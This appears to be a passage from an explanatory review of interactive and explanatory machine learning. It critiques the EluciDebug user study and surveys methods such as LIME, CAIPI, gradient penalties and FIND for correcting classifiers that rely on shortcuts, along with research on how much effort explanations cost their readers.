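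Each correction took longer in the explanation group, however. That group made about 108 corrections in half an hour, or one every 17 seconds, while the label-only group made one every 10 seconds. The scores after 30 minutes are therefore the better comparison for someone who cares about how long the work takes.

### With all the words, labelling did better

Text classifiers often use most or all of the words in their training messages. After the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues retrained each participant's classifier on every word in the messages that person had labelled. This reversed the order of the groups, with the label-only group averaging 0.94 and the explanation group 0.87.

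The same labels from the label-only group produced an F1 score of 0.77 with ten words and 0.94 with all of them, so the ten-word limit had lowered that group's score. The limit was meant to keep the explanations readable, but the label-only group had no explanations. Someone building a program that learns only from labels would have no reason to impose the limit.

The limit also affected the two groups differently. The label-only program chose its ten best words afresh after every label. The full version never did this, but its users could change the list, and they ended with about 36 words on average. The longer list probably doesn't fully explain their better scores, because going from ten to 50 automatically chosen words had made no difference in the researchers' own trial. Users may also have chosen better words than the program did, since a hockey fan can add "goalie" before any message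 containing it has reached the folder.

The all-words analysis used people's labels but not their changes to the words. With the full vocabulary, a classifier trained on the explanation group's 47 labels scored slightly higher (0.87) than one that used the same labels and 61 word changes with a short word list (0.85). The paper does not report whether this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also did not test a classifier that used both the full vocabulary and the word changes, which would have shown whether the changes still help when a program can use every word.

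Some people in the explanation group hardly used labels. Three labelled no messages, so their all-words classifiers had only the ten starting messages to learn from. Everyone in the label-only group labelled at least 56. Kulesza and colleagues suspect that the word controls discouraged people from labelling, and suggest that a program offering both may need to point out how useful labels can be.

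One part of the all-words analysis does favour explanatory debugging. The researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of corrections, to check that the label-only group had done better because it gave more labels. In this comparison, the explanation group's classifiers were at least as good, even though the analysis left out that group's word changes, which made up many of its corrections. Each label from the explanation group must therefore usually have been more useful. The explanations may have helped people spot the messages that would most improve the classifier. Alternatively, people may have fixed the easy cases by changing words and labelled only the messages that were still misclassified.

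The reversal matters less to a user who has few messages. Alice may not have 182 suitable messages from Bob to label, and a new folder has none, but she can still tell the program which words to look for. Someone with a large archive that she can file quickly would do better with an ordinary classifier and half an hour of labelling.

### Which part helped?

The explanation group had both explanations and word corrections, and the label-only group had neither, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. People might have done just as well typing useful words into a plain box, without seeing the program's reasoning. Finding out would take two more groups, one that could correct words without seeing explanations and one that could see explanations but correct only labels. Kulesza and colleagues did not test explanations without word corrections, but they expected them to frustrate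 people, who would see what was wrong and have no clear way to fix it.

EluciDebug followed all seven principles to some degree, so its results also can't show whether the undo button, the arrows or the short list of words made a difference.

Participants' comments suggest that both parts mattered. One member of the label-only group found the program annoying because he didn't know what its predictions were based on, and another complained that there was no way to highlight key words. On a six-point scale of helpfulness, the explanation group rated its version 4.8 and the label-only group rated its version 4.3. Since nobody tried both versions, these ratings are not direct comparisons.

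### Did people understand the program better?

After the task, the researchers tested participants' mental models. They handed out three short messages about swimming and tennis and said that the software had learned from these alone. Participants then read 12 more messages of one or two sentences and wrote which topic the software would choose and why. The researchers marked only the reason, because people could guess the topic. A correct reason earned two points and a partly correct one earned one point, for a maximum of 24. The marker did not know which group each person belonged to.

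Each message tested one of three influences on the classification. In some messages, an obviously relevant word determined the classification, such as one related to swimming. In others, the deciding word had nothing to do with either sport but happened to occur in the training messages, as "Friday" did in the hockey folder. In the rest, only the relative size of the folders mattered.

| What decided the prediction | Maximum | Label-only group | Explanation group |
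|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious word | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| An unrelated word | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Folder size | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The explanation group scored 52% higher overall, and about three quarters of its lead came from the unrelated words. A user needs this kind of understanding to find a shortcut such as "Friday".

But during the test, the explanation group had a sheet with an Important words display for the swimming and tennis messages, like the one they had used in the program. The label-only group had to work out from the three messages alone which words might matter. Some of the difference may therefore come from the sheet rather than from what people had learned.

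The researchers would have measured people's mental models more cleanly by giving both groups the sheet or neither. Still, there is a case for providing it, because anyone using EluciDebug has the same display on screen, so the test resembled ordinary use. The sheet also didn't help anyone who didn't understand that every listed word counts, even one unrelated to the topic.

The scores for folder size add to this doubt. Most people in both groups gave no correct answers about it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The explanation group did well on what the sheet of important words showed, but the sheet didn't cover folder size, so they would have had to remember it from the bar graph shown beside every message they opened. The graph may also have been easy to ignore at first, since the folders began with five messages each and their sizes made no difference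 to the predictions.

Users who overlook the role of folder size can make mistakes. The message with "goalie" and "inning", for example, had a 40% chance of being hockey before the user changed anything. If she filed three times as many hockey messages as baseball messages and the word probabilities stayed the same, that chance would rise to 67%. The message would move to the hockey folder, and a user who thought only about words would look for a faulty word that didn't exist.

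Kulesza and colleagues also found that people with higher test scores tended to have better classifiers, but the correlation was fairly weak (0.28, where 1 is perfect). It was also calculated across both groups together. The explanation group had higher test scores and, with the program as used, better classifiers. That difference alone could produce a correlation even if understanding made no difference within either group.

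### Was it more work?

Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference between the groups. In their discussion, however, they write that explanatory debugging improved people's mental models "without a perceived increase in task load". The result doesn't support that stronger claim, because a real difference can fail to reach significance if there are too few participants or their answers vary too much, as *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains.

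Seventy-seven people is a small sample for this purpose. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests that psychologists should usually want to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two separate groups, a study needs about 100 people in each. With groups of 37 and 40, the chance is only about 40%. If EluciDebug was moderately more or less tiring to use, the experiment would probably have missed it.

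Large differences in workload can show up even in small groups. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare workers to improve a diabetes-prediction program by changing its training data. One group saw explanations of the data, another saw explanations of the model, and a group of only 18 saw both. The people who saw both improved the program most but also reported a significantly higher workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Every group saw explanations, so the study doesn't show how much workload they add compared with having none. But the questionnaire can detect the added workload of extra explanations when it is large enough, which makes a very large difference in the EluciDebug experiment less likely.

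The explanation group had more displays to understand and more choices to make, but they read about half as many messages, so the two effects may also have cancelled out. One person in the label-only group remarked, "That was a long 30 minutes." The groups could have had similar questionnaire totals for different reasons, such as more thinking in one and more tedium in the other.

To support a claim of equal workload, the researchers would have needed an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure that starts with choosing the smallest difference that would matter. If that were five points on the questionnaire's 100-point scale, say, the researchers would test separately whether they could rule out an increase and a decrease of at least that size. They would have grounds for calling the workloads practically the same only if they could rule out both. The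 researchers' paper gives no workload scores for either group, so readers can't run the test.

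## How can a correction to an explanation change a neural network?

Users of EluciDebug can change a word's effect by dragging a bar because its classifier keeps a separate number for every word in each folder. A neural network has no such number for a word like "Friday". It passes the whole message through several layers of calculation, each of which combines the results of the layer before. The effect of "Friday" depends on the words around it and on many internal values that the network also uses for other words, so nobody can adjust that effect by hand without changing the effects of other words too.

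*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) divides a neural text classifier into two parts. The early layers turn a message into a list of numbers, and the final layer weighs those numbers to choose a category. The final layer resembles a simple classifier, except that its inputs have no names, so a user could adjust their weights but would not know what she was changing.

Researchers have applied users' corrections to neural networks by altering the training data, changing what training penalises, disconnecting parts of the network, and building networks whose internal parts have names. In each case, the user first needs an explanation she can correct.

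### Explaining a classifier from the outside

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that can explain any classifier without looking inside it. LIME alters the item being classified, sends the altered versions to the classifier and records how the prediction changes.

In an invented example, a network gives a message containing "Friday" and "inning" a 60% probability of being about hockey. LIME deletes words from the message and runs the network on each altered version.

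| Words left in the message | Probability of hockey |
|---|---|
| "Friday" and "inning" | 60% |
| "inning" | 30% |
| "Friday" | 80% |
| Neither | 50% |

LIME then fits these results with a simple formula that has a starting value and a weight for each word. A starting value of 0.5, plus 0.3 for "Friday" and minus 0.2 for "inning", reproduces all four results. LIME therefore presents "Friday" to the user as evidence for hockey and "inning" as weaker evidence against it.

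A real message has too many words for LIME to try every combination, and the formula rarely fits exactly. LIME therefore takes a random sample of altered messages and chooses the weights that minimise the total error:

Error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

For each altered message z, f(z) is the network's prediction and g(z) is the formula's. The factor π(z) is larger for messages closer to the original, so the formula describes the network's behaviour only near that message. LIME also limits the number of words in the formula, often to ten or fewer. With pictures, it greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

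Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful, meaning true to what the classifier does, on simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any item. LIME found more than 90% of the words that mattered. But a neural network may behave in ways that LIME's simple formulas can't capture. For example, if a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch of the picture is responsible.

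LIME can also explain the same prediction differently on a second run, because its samples are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether non-experts could use LIME to improve a classifier. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older and simpler method than a neural network, and it separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was 94% accurate on posts from the same newsgroups but only 57% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. It did worse on the web pages partly because it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, nearly all of them about atheism.

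Crowd workers looked at ten posts with explanations and marked words to delete. The researchers removed those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers, for three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people produced an improved classifier in about 11 minutes of work.

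Deleting a word everywhere is a blunt correction, and it has no good equivalent for pictures, because the pixels in one corner may show a watermark in one photograph and an animal's ear in another. For such cases, the system needs a correction that applies to a particular part of a particular item.

### Teaching with counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning and a method for it called CAIPI, which adds explanations to active learning. The program chooses an unlabelled item, predicts its category and shows the user a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the user only gives the right category. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not have counted.

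CAIPI would therefore have the user mark "Friday" when the classifier put a hockey message in the right folder because of that word, but not when it misfiled the baseball message.

Suppose such a message arrives and the user marks the word "Friday". The program adds the message to the hockey folder, along with three copies that replace "Friday" with "Tuesday", "lunch" and "tonight" respectively. The copies keep the hockey label, so they are counterexamples to the idea that "Friday" is a sign of hockey.

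Before the correction, "Friday" counted four to one for hockey. It now appears in five of nine hockey messages and still in one of the five baseball messages, so the odds fall to about 2.8 to one. After ten such corrections, it would appear in 14 of 45 hockey messages, and the odds would be about 1.6 to one. A neural network doesn't calculate these odds, but it learns from the same data, in which "Friday" is now a much weaker clue.

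The example also shows two drawbacks. The shortcut weakens only gradually, and the hockey folder has grown to 45 messages while the baseball folder still has five. Unless the user also corrects some baseball messages, this imbalance can give the program a new bias toward hockey.

The user only has to mark parts of an explanation, and the method works with any classifier that learns from examples. However, the program has to retrain on the enlarged data after each answer, and the classifier must be capable of learning the intended rule. Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on small coloured images whose labels two different rules explained equally well. The counterexamples had little effect on a standard support vector machine but a clear effect on a version designed to rely on few features.

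A larger test used pictures of clothing in ten categories. The researchers put a small grey patch in a corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch indicated the category, while in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained on these pictures was only 48% accurate in the test. Adding one counterexample for each training picture, a copy in which the patch had a random shade, raised accuracy to 82%, and it passed 85% with more copies. Every picture received a perfect correction from a program that knew where the patch was, and no person took part.

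Teso and Kersting did question people, but about their beliefs. Seventeen undergraduates from an introductory deep learning course read three scripted training sessions, in which a program was learning to recognise tiny black-and-white images with both top corners white. The program made five predictions in each session, and the last two were correct. The sessions had the same images, predictions and labels, and differed only in the explanations.

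| Share of students answering yes | No explanations | Explanations become correct | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to test it on ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

The students evidently used the explanations to judge the program. But there were so few students that 12% is two people, as is the difference between 65% and 76%. The students didn't correct anything, so the questionnaire doesn't show whether people can give CAIPI the marks it needs.

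### Penalising the wrong reasons

A network can also learn from a correction without any new examples. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. Their loss has three terms:

Loss = Σ −y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A × g)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. For each item, y is 1 for the right category and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network gives each category. The term is close to zero when the right category's probability is close to 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

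The middle term penalizes the network for relying on features the user considers irrelevant. The user supplies a mask, A, that has a 1 for each feature she considers irrelevant to an item and a 0 for every other feature. The gradient g measures how sharply the network's output would change if a feature changed slightly. Ross and colleagues calculate it from the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, summed over all categories. Only gradients on marked features add to this term, and larger gradients add more.

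The last term is a standard one that keeps the network's weights, θ, small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

Suppose a picture has one marked pixel. Using that pixel, the network gives the right category a probability of 0.7, so the label term is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. If the gradient on the pixel is 0.02 and λ₁ is 1,000, the value the researchers mostly used, the penalty is 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4, and the two terms add up to 0.76. A network that didn't use the pixel and gave the right category a probability of only 0.6 would have a label term of 0.51 and no penalty. Training would favour this second network because its total is lower, even though it gives the right category a lower probability.

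Ross and colleagues penalise wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones because they don't know in advance how large the gradient for a relevant feature should be. They penalise the use of marked features rather than forbid it because a person's marks may be imprecise. The network can still use a marked feature if it improves label prediction enough, so this method applies feedback less strictly than EluciDebug is designed to.

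The usual way to choose λ₁, trying several values on spare labelled data, can fail because those data often contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest setting λ₁ so that the label term and the penalty are about equal in size. If λ₁ is far too high, the network stops learning from the labels and does no better than guessing.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade revealed the digit during training but not in the test. Without the penalty, the network was over 99% accurate on the training pictures but 55% accurate in the test. When the patches were marked and the penalty applied, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as for a similar network on ordinary digits. The researchers again supplied the masks themselves rather than getting them from users.

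People may not need to mark every picture, which would be impractical. In a test on small coloured images, about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the training data, were enough to make the network switch from one rule to another. When the researchers included some images with masks in every training batch, 50 masks were enough.

They also tried a method that needs no masks. It trains one network, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the features the first relied on most, and repeats. The user would then choose the network that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits with patches, the second network already did not rely on the patch.

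*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods under the same conditions, using simulated feedback for all of them. The table shows test accuracy for counterexamples and the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The skin pictures come from a real medical collection in which some images contain a coloured patch.

| Training | Digits with patches | Clothing with patches | Skin pictures |
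|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Labels only, on pictures without patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

Both methods almost completely removed the effect of the artificial patches, but neither improved accuracy on the skin pictures. The penalty needed only a few dozen masks, while counterexamples needed considerably more. The penalty worked almost as well when the masks covered only part of the patch. With these partial masks, the gain from counterexamples on the digits fell from 20 percentage points to about seven, because the copies still contained the rest of the patch.

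Friedrich and colleagues also tried masks unrelated to the patch. A method that relies on the content of its feedback should gain nothing from them. CDEP, one of the six methods, improved accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points with these masks and 18.2 points with correct ones, so its improvement evidently had little to do with what the simulated user had marked.

The penalty can also correct a network that is already trained. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks on labels alone for 50 passes through the data, until the networks relied on the patches, and then applied the corrections. The networks recovered with four of the six methods, including the gradient penalty and counterexamples. With the penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before it rose, which would confuse a user watching for the effect of her correction.

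### Switching off what a network has learned

CAIPI and the gradient penalty both rely on corrections to individual items. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues wanted to let people inspect the whole model, as EluciDebug's bar chart does. Their framework, FIND, labels the numbers that reach the final layer and lets people disconnect the bad ones.

The researchers used a convolutional network, which scans a text for short patterns, with 30 learned features that each respond to phrases of two, three or four words. FIND identifies the phrases in the training data that activate a feature most strongly and displays them as a word cloud. One cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". People say which category the cloud suggests, or that it suggests none. If their answer doesn't match how the final layer uses the feature, FIND sets the feature's connections to zero. It then retrains only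 the final layer on the original data.

FIND needs much less retraining than CAIPI and doesn't require anyone to mark individual items. Its test of human feedback was also better, because real people corrected neural networks. Ten crowd workers answered each question, and FIND used their majority vote or average score. The researchers repeated every test on three networks and averaged the results.

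The first experiment tested whether people could judge a network's features from word clouds. Workers rated the features of networks trained on only 500 restaurant reviews or 100 product reviews. Disabling the ten best-rated features damaged the networks much more than disabling the ten worst-rated. Removing the worst ten slightly improved the restaurant classifier but slightly harmed the product classifier, so even features that looked useless to people held some information.

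Another experiment tested whether people could make a classifier less biased. A network classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. The workers' answers disabled about 11 of its 30 features. Measures of the gap between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives.

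The same procedure made a detector of abusive language more biased. The detector tended to treat harmless remarks about women as abusive. Many of its features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers reasonably said that these features were relevant to abuse, so FIND kept them. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced the bias on almost every measure but lowered F1 by up to four points.

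A word or a pixel can be clearly relevant or irrelevant, but a learned feature may combine relevant and irrelevant information. The user can only keep or discard the whole feature.

The last experiment tested networks on texts unlike those they were trained on. One network had learned to tell atheist from Christian newsgroup posts, partly by the writers' names. Disabling about 14 of its features, based on the workers' answers, lowered F1 from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroups but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on religious web pages. Networks trained on clothing reviews improved less on music and restaurant reviews, because most of their features were already sensible.

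Checking 30 word clouds is manageable, but BERT, a larger language model from 2018, has 768 features before its final layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also had less success with networks that read a text word by word, possibly because the word clouds didn't describe those networks' features accurately.

### Correcting concepts and prototypes

A network can be wrong even when the explanation highlights the right part of the picture. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, illustrate this with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit has its own colour in the training pictures, but not in the test pictures. A network was 100% accurate on the training pictures and 23% accurate on the test pictures, because it had learned the colours. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the explanation highlighted the zero. A user can't correct this by marking pixels,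 since the pixels that carry the misleading colour also form the digit.

The user needs to be able to say "ignore the colour". *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) had noted that gradient penalties work poorly for abstract instructions that don't correspond to input features. Stammer and colleagues therefore built a network in two stages. The first turns a picture into a table, with a row for each object and columns for its position, shape, size, material and colour. The second classifies the picture from the table alone.

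Suppose a picture belongs to a category if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, but all the large cubes in the training pictures are grey. The explanation shows which cells of the table the network used, including the colour of the cube. The user marks the colour as irrelevant, and the system applies a penalty like Ross and colleagues' to cells instead of pixels. She can apply this correction to one picture, every picture in a category or the whole collection, so a single instruction can replace thousands of masks.

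Stammer and colleagues tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, where marking regions of the picture couldn't isolate the shortcuts. Their annotations about concepts steered the network away from these shortcuts. The network still needs retraining with the extra penalty, and someone has to decide beforehand which concepts the table will contain. If a shortcut depends on shadows and the table has no column for them, the user has to mark pixels instead.

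Users can also correct prototypes, which fall between pixels and named concepts. A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with typical parts it has learned, so it might recognise a bird by a patch that resembles a stored wing. The user can reject a stored patch that shows a branch instead of part of a bird. Teso and colleagues list one such method, ProtoPDebug, which turns the feedback into an extra term in the loss, so it too requires further training. The user has to recognise what the patch shows, but she doesn't need a word for what is wrong.

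### When the explanation improves and the behaviour doesn't

All these methods assume that the explanation is faithful. If it leaves out a shortcut, the user has nothing to correct. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the more general point that people have to detect shortcuts before they can remove them.

An explanation can miss a feature that the network uses. Ross and colleagues trained a network on measurements of iris flowers combined with measurements from breast cancer samples. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements, which shows that it used them. LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data, but the gradients did reveal the flower measurements. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar failure with GradCAM, a common method that highlights regions of a picture. For one digit, GradCAM did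 not highlight the corner patch, although the network's test accuracy showed that the network relied on the patches.

Training a network on an explanation may also teach it just to produce a better-looking explanation. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly explanations highlighted the patch on the digits. After training with the gradient penalty, the score fell from 23% to zero when they explained the network with gradients, but only from 60% to 32% when they used LIME. A user who saw only the gradients would conclude that the network no longer used the patch.

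A network can have zero gradients on a marked feature for every training item and still change its answer when that feature changes substantially, because a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change to one item. Similarly, a staircase is flat in the middle of each step but still climbs. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for a simple mathematical model and reproduced it in a small neural network.

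Forcing the network's output to change gradually everywhere would prevent sudden jumps, but it would also weaken the response to features that matter. Heo and colleagues instead altered the marked parts of the input during training and required the network to keep giving the right label. This resembles CAIPI's use of counterexamples, but the most effective versions search for the alteration that most disrupts the network's prediction instead of choosing one at random.

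The researchers compared the methods on digits with a decoy beside them, photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and pictures of skin, using masks from existing datasets. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst, such as one digit or skin pictures without a patch, because a network that relies on a shortcut can still have a high average accuracy.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin pictures |
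|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Small random alterations | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Most damaging alterations | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Most damaging alterations and penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

The combination did far better than either method alone on the digits, where the decoy filled half the picture. With so many irrelevant pixels, the search often misses the most damaging change, and the penalty helps suppress what remains. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) also concluded from a mathematical analysis that common gradient penalties can give only limited protection.

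The results for the skin pictures need to be broken down by type of lesion. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, so a network could use the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 56% to 67%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 80% to 63%, so the corrected network missed more cancers. The combined method reached about 70% on both groups.

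A network may also replace one shortcut with another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised a network for relying on the patches in their skin pictures, the new explanations highlighted the dark corners of the photographs. They regard this as a benefit of repeating the process, since the correction exposed a previously unknown shortcut, but it also means that one round of marking may not be enough.

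### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a hybrid of the two on photographs without planted patches. The networks had to classify the person in each picture as male or female, a task in which classifiers often rely on the background. The researchers labelled 1,830 photographs and simulated feedback by marking everything outside existing outlines of the people as irrelevant.

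The corrections generally brought the explanations closer to the person's outlines. With the best version of CAIPI, the overlap between the highlighted area and the outline rose from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%. The gradient penalty alone gave accuracies between 68% and 72%. One version of the hybrid raised the overlap to 0.46 with an accuracy of 74.9%, which is about one more correct picture than the uncorrected network in a test set of 257. Since the researchers tried 22 settings, one or two could easily have matched the uncorrected network's accuracy by chance.

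Satriani and colleagues also report that the corrections made the networks fairer, because errors were more evenly divided between men and women. Women accounted for 53.8% of the errors in the uncorrected network and 52.0% in the version of CAIPI with the best overlap. But the errors became more even because that version made more of them for both groups. On 257 pictures, these shares correspond to about 30 misclassified men and 35 women before the correction, and about 42 men and 45 women after it.

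The study suggests showing people items that the network classifies confidently and correctly, because corrections usually helped more on these than on items it was unsure about. Active learning normally favours the unsure items, which are good for collecting labels, but confident, correct predictions give users a better chance to notice when the network is right for the wrong reason.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) continues a separate line of theoretical work on how many mistakes a program can make while a teacher corrects it by pointing to features. An earlier result allows for a teacher who sometimes breaks the rules, and its limit on mistakes depends on how often that happens. These guarantees apply to a formal protocol and don't show how a particular neural network would respond to a particular person's corrections.

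Simulated corrections can restore nearly all the lost accuracy on planted patches, but on ordinary photographs they have so far mostly improved the explanations. The simulated users traced each person to the exact pixel, which gave them an advantage over real users. Satriani and colleagues suggest that practical systems would need to accept boxes or rough outlines, and they name a study with human users as the next step.

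## What does an explanation cost the person who reads it?

The hockey fan has to read an explanation before she can correct it, and she may reasonably decide it isn't worth the trouble. Alan Blackwell's 2002 attention investment model treats this decision as an investment. As Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues explain in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), the model predicts that people will use even a demanding explanation if they expect the benefit to outweigh both the costs, such as their time, and the risk of getting nothing in return.

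Suppose (the numbers are invented) the fan expects the program to repeat its mistake on 20 more messages, and moving each one would take her ten seconds. Reading the explanation and making a correction would take 90 seconds and could save her 200. If she thinks the correction has a 60% chance of working, she can expect to save 120 seconds, so reading is worthwhile. If she thinks the chance is 30%, she can expect to save only 60 seconds and is better off moving the messages herself.

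She makes this estimate before she reads the explanation, so she may skip one that would have helped. A user who can't change the program has even less reason to read one. Kulesza and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Bunt and colleagues, who found that people with no direct control over a program's reasoning had very little interest in explanations of it.

### How researchers measure the cost

Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret. Someone who spends a minute on an explanation may be confused or interested, and someone who spends five seconds may have understood it at once or ignored it.

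Errors show whether people could use what they read. But a careful person who finds an explanation difficult may slow down instead of making mistakes, so a study that counts only errors can miss the difficulty.

People can rate their effort directly on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but they usually answer it after a whole session, so their ratings combine the work of reading explanations with everything else they did. Researchers often use only some of its questions, which makes scores hard to compare between studies.

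Recall tests measure what people remember later, but not how hard it was to learn. They also matter less for a program like EluciDebug, which keeps its explanation on the screen.

### How much time does each extra line take?

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how long people took to check a recommendation against a list of rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could change one property at a time. Participants saw some facts about an alien, rules describing its tastes in food, and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. They had no prior knowledge of aliens' tastes, so they had to rely on the explanation. In a parallel version, the aliens had symptoms and needed medicine.

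In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) added two tasks to the experiments. In one, people used the rules to predict a recommendation. In the other, they had to work out whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

Both teams varied the number of lines, the length of each line, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. In the email program, for example, a rule list could define "equipment" as "puck or stick" and use "equipment" in later rules, or it could write out "puck or stick" each time.

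The table shows the average change in response time, in seconds, with the food version before the medicine version. It covers only correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
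| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |

New concepts added the most time. In the later figures, going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten adds about nine. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in all four experiments that tested them. Repeated conditions had a significant effect in only one of four, although designers of rule lists had often tried to avoid repetition.

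Named concepts slowed readers down in both studies, though both teams had expected them to save time. Readers have to find a named concept's definition as well as the rule that uses it. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, each named concept appeared only twice, so people had little chance to benefit from learning it. Names that users already know or see every day might work better, but neither team tested this.

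Changes to the rules affected participants' accuracy much less than their response time. Lage and colleagues found that no change had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. When they imposed time limits in pilot tests, accuracy fell sharply.

People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. This may be the most relevant result for debugging, because a user who wonders what would happen if "Friday" counted for less is asking a similar question.

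These times don't transfer directly to other explanations. Between the two papers, the time added by each extra line fell from about 3.5 seconds to about one. Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 participants in the earlier experiments and 367 of 900 in the later ones. People who found the rules hardest to follow are therefore largely missing from the results.

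### Can a shorter explanation be harder to use?

The alien experiments suggest keeping explanations short, but every explanation they tested contained all the information needed for the answer. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues studied what happens when an explanation leaves things out or simplifies them.

Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a program had chosen for them. The program compared each person's favourite artists with the habits of about 200,000 listeners and found 15 with similar taste. It took more artists from those 15, then selected songs by features such as tempo and loudness, using the combined predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree makes its prediction through a series of tests.

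After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the program had chosen it. Participants could consult paper explanations, which came in four versions.

| Version | How it explained the choice of song | What else it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | The 100 trees, with a sample of four | All 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty and a flow chart of the whole process |
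| Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | Ten similar listeners and the certainty |
| Sound but incomplete | The 100 trees, with a sample of four | Five similar listeners |
| Complete but simplified | A single feature, such as loudness | The same as the sound and complete version |

All four groups also had a full list of the features the program could use.

The researchers expected the medium version to strike the best balance and the fullest version, which was both sound and complete, to overwhelm people. Instead, people with the fullest version had three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of those with the medium version scored near the bottom. Some of the worst scores also came from people with the sound but incomplete version.

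But the medium group had five people and the others had four each, so one unusually attentive person could change the ranking. Kulesza and colleagues presented the study as qualitative. Their scoring also somewhat favoured the more complete versions. For instance, participants gained credit for correctly describing how the program chose artists, which the flow chart explained.

To estimate whether the explanations seemed worth the trouble, the researchers added two ratings of benefit and subtracted three NASA-TLX ratings, for mental demand, effort and frustration. The complete but simplified version scored highest, with more than three times the score of either the medium version or the sound but incomplete one. The sound and complete version also did well. The sound but incomplete version had the highest perceived costs, and one person using it said she was still trying to understand the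 song sheet.

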